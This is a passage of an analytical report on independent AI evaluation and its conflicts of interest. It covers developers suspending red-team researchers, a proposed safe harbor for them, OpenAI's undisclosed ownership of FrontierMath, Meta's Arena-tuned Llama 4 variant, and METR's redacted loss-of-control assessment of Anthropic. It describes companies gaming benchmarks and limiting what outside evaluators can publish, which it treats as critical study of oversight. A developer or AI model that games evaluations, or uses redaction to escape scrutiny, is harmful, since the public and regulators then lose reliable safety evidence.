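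Longpre and colleagues knew that OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had suspended people for public-interest research. Midjourney, which makes an image generator, did so most often. Longpre and colleagues described only one case in detail, that of their co-author Reid Southen, an artist whom Midjourney repeatedly suspended over his work on what he called its plagiarism problem. They kept most of the other cases anonymous, so readers can't tell how common suspensions were or judge the companies' reasons. They based their account of researchers' fears on informal discussions with colleagues who did this kind of work, and acknowledged that this left out anyone who had been too worried to start.

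They also compared the policies of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Inflection, Meta, Midjourney and Cohere. Only Google and Inflection gave users any justification when they enforced their rules, and only OpenAI, Inflection and Midjourney appeared to have an appeals process. Some companies already had safe harbors, but these mainly covered conventional security research, such as finding ways to break into accounts. Meta and Anthropic also kept the sole right to decide whether a researcher had acted in good faith, which gives little protection to someone whose findings embarrass the company.

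Four of the seven companies ran programs that gave selected researchers access. Longpre and colleagues welcomed these programs, especially those with free credits, but called them an inadequate substitute for independent access. They argued that the programs reached too few people, had too little money, and let the companies choose who would study them. Applicants without contacts might never hear back, and Longpre and colleagues had a strong impression that knowing OpenAI's employees helped.

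HELM is open to a similar objection, since CRFM got its access through relationships with developers. This is an inference, as Longpre and colleagues criticized the companies' programs. But it means Liang and Bommasani were criticizing a system that had worked fairly well for them.

In the legal part of the proposal, a company would promise not to sue good-faith researchers under two US laws, one against unauthorized access to computers and one against breaking digital locks on copyrighted works. In the technical part, it would promise to make all reasonable efforts not to penalize researchers' accounts, and to restore any it had wrongly suspended. The company could not be the only judge of whether a researcher had acted in good faith. Researchers would have to protect users' data, avoid disrupting the service and report flaws promptly. They might also have to keep the details of a flaw confidential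 for an agreed period, usually 90 days.

A provider would still need some way to tell researchers from attackers. Longpre and colleagues suggested that universities and nonprofits could vouch for researchers in advance and take responsibility for any misuse. Alternatively, the provider could keep control of access but answer applications by a deadline, give reasons and allow appeals, ideally with independent reviewers. The first option is more independent of the provider, but Longpre and colleagues recognized that a provider might accept only a few partners and exclude its critics.

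After reading an early draft, OpenAI extended its safe harbor to "model vulnerability research" and "academic model safety research", though Longpre and colleagues found the scope of the new protection unclear. At about the same time, OpenAI was arguing in court that *The New York Times* had in effect hacked its model to gather evidence for a copyright lawsuit. An academic is in a different position from a newspaper suing the company, but HELM had also tested OpenAI's models for copied text, and the argument might well have worried a researcher planning a similar test.

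The proposed safe harbor protects people who test systems that are already public, so it would not have given CRFM access to the three closed models. It would mainly have helped researchers with ordinary accounts, who could then have checked the results CRFM got with donated credits.

### OpenAI's funding of FrontierMath

An evaluator can also depend on a provider for money. In November 2024 the research group Epoch AI announced FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems, without revealing that OpenAI had paid for it. In December OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved about 25% of the problems; earlier models had solved about 2%. Epoch disclosed the partnership around then, but explained its terms only after complaints the following month.

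OpenAI commissioned and owned 300 problems, according to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*. It had access to all the problems and their solutions, except for a set of 50, for which it would receive only the problems. Epoch was free to test any company's models and publish the results. But it could not share the problems and answers with anyone else without OpenAI's written permission, so OpenAI could study material that its rivals could not.

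The contract also barred Epoch from naming OpenAI publicly without permission, which delayed the disclosure. Epoch asked for permission before the November announcement and received it shortly before OpenAI presented o3. Even then, Epoch did not mention that OpenAI owned the problems and could see them. The contract did allow Epoch to tell the mathematicians who wrote the problems that an AI company was sponsoring the work, so Epoch was responsible for leaving many of them uninformed.

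*FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, described why contributors might feel misled. They had signed confidentiality agreements and been instructed not to discuss the problems by email. The writer believed most of them expected only Epoch to hold the problems and run the benchmark.

Epoch's Tamay Besiroglu conceded that "we should have pushed harder" for the right to be transparent from the start, in a statement quoted in The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*. He defended the benchmark, saying that OpenAI had verbally agreed not to train its models on the problems and that a separate set would allow independent checks.

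Both safeguards were weaker than they sounded. Outsiders can't verify a verbal agreement, and a company can benefit from a test without training on it, for instance by trying several versions of a model on the problems and keeping the best. Epoch's statement contains no evidence that OpenAI did this. *bruce's Shortform*, on the Effective Altruism Forum, pointed out that the separate set was also unfinished. Epoch itself wrote in its statement that it was still "finalizing" the 50 problems, so they could not have been used to check o3's score in December.

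Fifty problems also make a rough check. A model that solves 25% of such problems on average would score between about 13% and 37% in 95% of tests of that size. The set could expose a model that had memorized most of the answers, but could easily miss a smaller advantage.

Epoch AI promised to tell future contributors about industry funding and data access before they took part, and to disclose both to the public. It did not promise to stop taking such funding, and OpenAI had already commissioned harder problems from it. Epoch said it had approached several potential funders before it partnered with OpenAI. That reasonably explains why it took the money, but not why OpenAI needed to own the test. HELM's donors gave CRFM access to their models, but CRFM chose the tests, which were open to everyone.

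### Llama 4 and Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena, a ranking that began at the University of California, Berkeley, has no fixed set of questions to leak. A visitor writes a prompt, two anonymous models answer it, and the visitor picks the better answer. Willison (2025) explained in *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena* that the votes produce ratings like those of chess players. On this scale, a model rated 100 points above another should win about 64% of the contests between them.

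In April 2025 Meta released Llama 4 Maverick, an open model, and advertised a rating that put it second in the Arena. The rating belonged to an experimental version that Meta had tuned for conversation, and people who downloaded Maverick got a different model. Meta's announcement mentioned the experimental version, and the company said it routinely tries out custom variants. The Arena team said Meta should have made the customization clearer. The team changed its rules to require fair and reproducible evaluations, published more than 2,000 of the contests for inspection, and added the downloadable version, which came 32nd.

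HELM could not rule out this kind of special endpoint for its closed models. Outsiders could expose it here because they could compare the public weights with the version in the Arena.

Later that month, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) argued in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that the problem went beyond one model. They analyzed about two million Arena contests and collected further data from January to March 2025 to identify models that companies were testing there anonymously. A few companies could enter several private variants of a model and choose which one to release. Singh and colleagues found that Meta had tested 27 before Llama 4. They also found that the Arena showed closed models to voters more often than open ones and removed fewer closed models. They estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of the Arena's data, while 83 open models together had received less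 than a third.

Private testing can raise a score through luck alone. Suppose a company enters 27 equally good variants and each rating has a typical random error of 10 points. The highest of the 27 ratings will be about 20 points too high on average. A 20-point lead corresponds to winning only about 53% of contests, but it can change the order of closely matched models.

The Arena team disputed this account, replying that it published a score only for the model a company released, so a company could not simply report its best private result. It also saw no sense in publishing scores for models that the public could not use. The team argued that selecting a variant people really prefer is an ordinary part of product development, and that new votes after release would gradually remove the effect of luck.

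That answers the point about luck well, but the larger complaint less well. A company with many private trials can also learn what Arena voters like and tune a model to please them, and fresh votes won't remove that advantage. The drop from second to 32nd when the Arena switched to the downloadable Maverick is far too large to be luck, and it suggests that tuning a model for the Arena's voters can make a large difference.

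Singh and colleagues had a stake in the dispute as well. Several worked at the research lab of Cohere, which competes with the companies they criticized, and they had noticed some of the problems while entering their own models. Their co-authors included Longpre and Kapoor, who led the safe-harbor paper. In *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, LMArena thanked the authors for their feedback and promised improvements to the Arena, but rejected some of their central claims.

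### METR's work inside Anthropic

METR, a nonprofit that studies whether AI developers are on track to lose control of their systems, avoids most of the financial ties in the earlier cases. It relies mainly on donations, has not accepted funding from AI companies, and refuses donations from employees of the leading ones. Its founder, Elizabeth Barnes, had earlier described a looser policy in *ElizabethBarnes's Quick takes*, when METR was open to gifts from individual employees, with limits such as excluding senior decision-makers.

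METR does accept free use of companies' models. It calls this access "significant" and uses it for engineering and research as well as evaluations. Barnes listed the free access among METR's conflicting incentives. METR also needs companies' permission to see what they keep private. *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 evaluation reports, 12 of which METR produced in partnership with developers. The other three, produced without company involvement, all concern DeepSeek and Qwen, Chinese model families whose weights anyone can download. METR is independent of company money, but the division between open and closed models still affects its work, as it did HELM's.

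In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR disclosed how cooperating with companies had affected its reporting. It had set a fairly high bar for contesting their redactions, had sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its main assessment, and had tried not to invite comparisons between companies. METR stood by its conclusions. Leaving out a poorly supported claim is good practice, but avoiding comparisons is harder to defend because the public has an interest in knowing which company is safer.

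In the autumn of 2026 METR got much closer access to Anthropic. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR employees worked at the company for eleven weeks, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staffing and the use of AI. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free tokens, which it used mostly to analyze the data.

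METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice its earlier rate, and that AI was responsible for most of the increase. The report also disclosed that Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and that it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was protecting information "that could accelerate other AI developers."

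The public evidence leaves a lot of room for doubt. On Anthropic's version of a broad index of AI capabilities, METR estimated that progress since October 2025 had been 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. A reader who finds "about twice as fast" more convincing than 1.4 has to rely partly on METR's judgment of documents that Anthropic won't release. Unlike CRFM, which published HELM's raw results but not the terms of its access, METR published its terms but could not publish much of the evidence.

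Those terms did give METR some protection. It could reveal that Anthropic had made redactions and say whether its own findings depended on the redacted material, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz praised Anthropic for allowing the investigation but would have preferred fewer redactions. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), he noted that the missing material included an analysis of bottlenecks that might slow progress, and suggested that Congress demand the full report.

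METR also used its access to criticize Anthropic. In August 2026 Anthropic published a report on the risks of its models and let METR read a private version. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's models as of mid-July was low. But it thought Anthropic might already have crossed its own early-warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research.

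In the public version, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research, but "not yet by a factor of 2." *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that the private version put the central estimate just below two and called a higher figure plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. Only an evaluator who had seen both versions could have made this criticism, and Anthropic did not use its redaction rights to prevent it. Of these cases, this one provides the best evidence that an evaluator can accept access on a company's terms and still contradict the company in public.

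Anthropic defended the arrangement in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). It argued that it could not publish everything relevant to safety, because some information was commercially sensitive or useful to malicious actors, but that outside evaluators could study this information and share their conclusions. Anthropic said these evaluators should hold no equity in the company they evaluate and should not depend on it financially or operationally.

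METR meets the financial part of that standard, but the operational part is less clear. Anthropic provided six METR employees with workspace and company equipment, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). METR could survive without Anthropic, but it could not continue this kind of work there if the company withdrew access. Irene Solaiman of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, said that access matters, but so do evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests. Other evaluators can't repeat METR's analysis unless Anthropic lets them see the same data.

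### European and US rules for outside evaluators

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which the European Commission published in July 2025, turns some of these voluntary arrangements into commitments. Signing is optional, and signatories can use the code to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. For the most capable models, signatories agree to involve independent external evaluators before release, with exceptions such as when a company searches for a qualified evaluator and can't find one. They also agree to give a suitable number of evaluators free access to these models after release, including to versions with fewer safeguards.

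The company still chooses the evaluators, but it has to publish its selection criteria. Evaluators get free access, so they don't pay for tokens, but they still have to cover their staff costs. The code also includes a protection similar to the 2024 safe harbor. Signatories promise not to retaliate, legally or technically, against these evaluators for testing a model or publishing their findings, as long as the evaluators follow certain rules. A company's disclosure policy can delay publication. The code protects publication more strongly than METR's agreement with Anthropic, but METR saw internal company data that evaluators can't get from model access alone.

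Companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. According to Anthropic, they pledged to partner with independent external auditors or evaluators. By mid-October, Anthropic was working with METR, the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture as evaluators.

A company that hires an auditor normally chooses and pays it, so the auditor has a reason to keep the client happy. Longpre and colleagues warned in 2024 about conflicts of interest when auditors are not selected independently. Financial auditors face similar pressure, but they also have professional standards and legal duties. Control over publication will matter at least as much as payment, since an auditor that reports only to the company can help it fix problems but can't tell the public whether the company fixed them.
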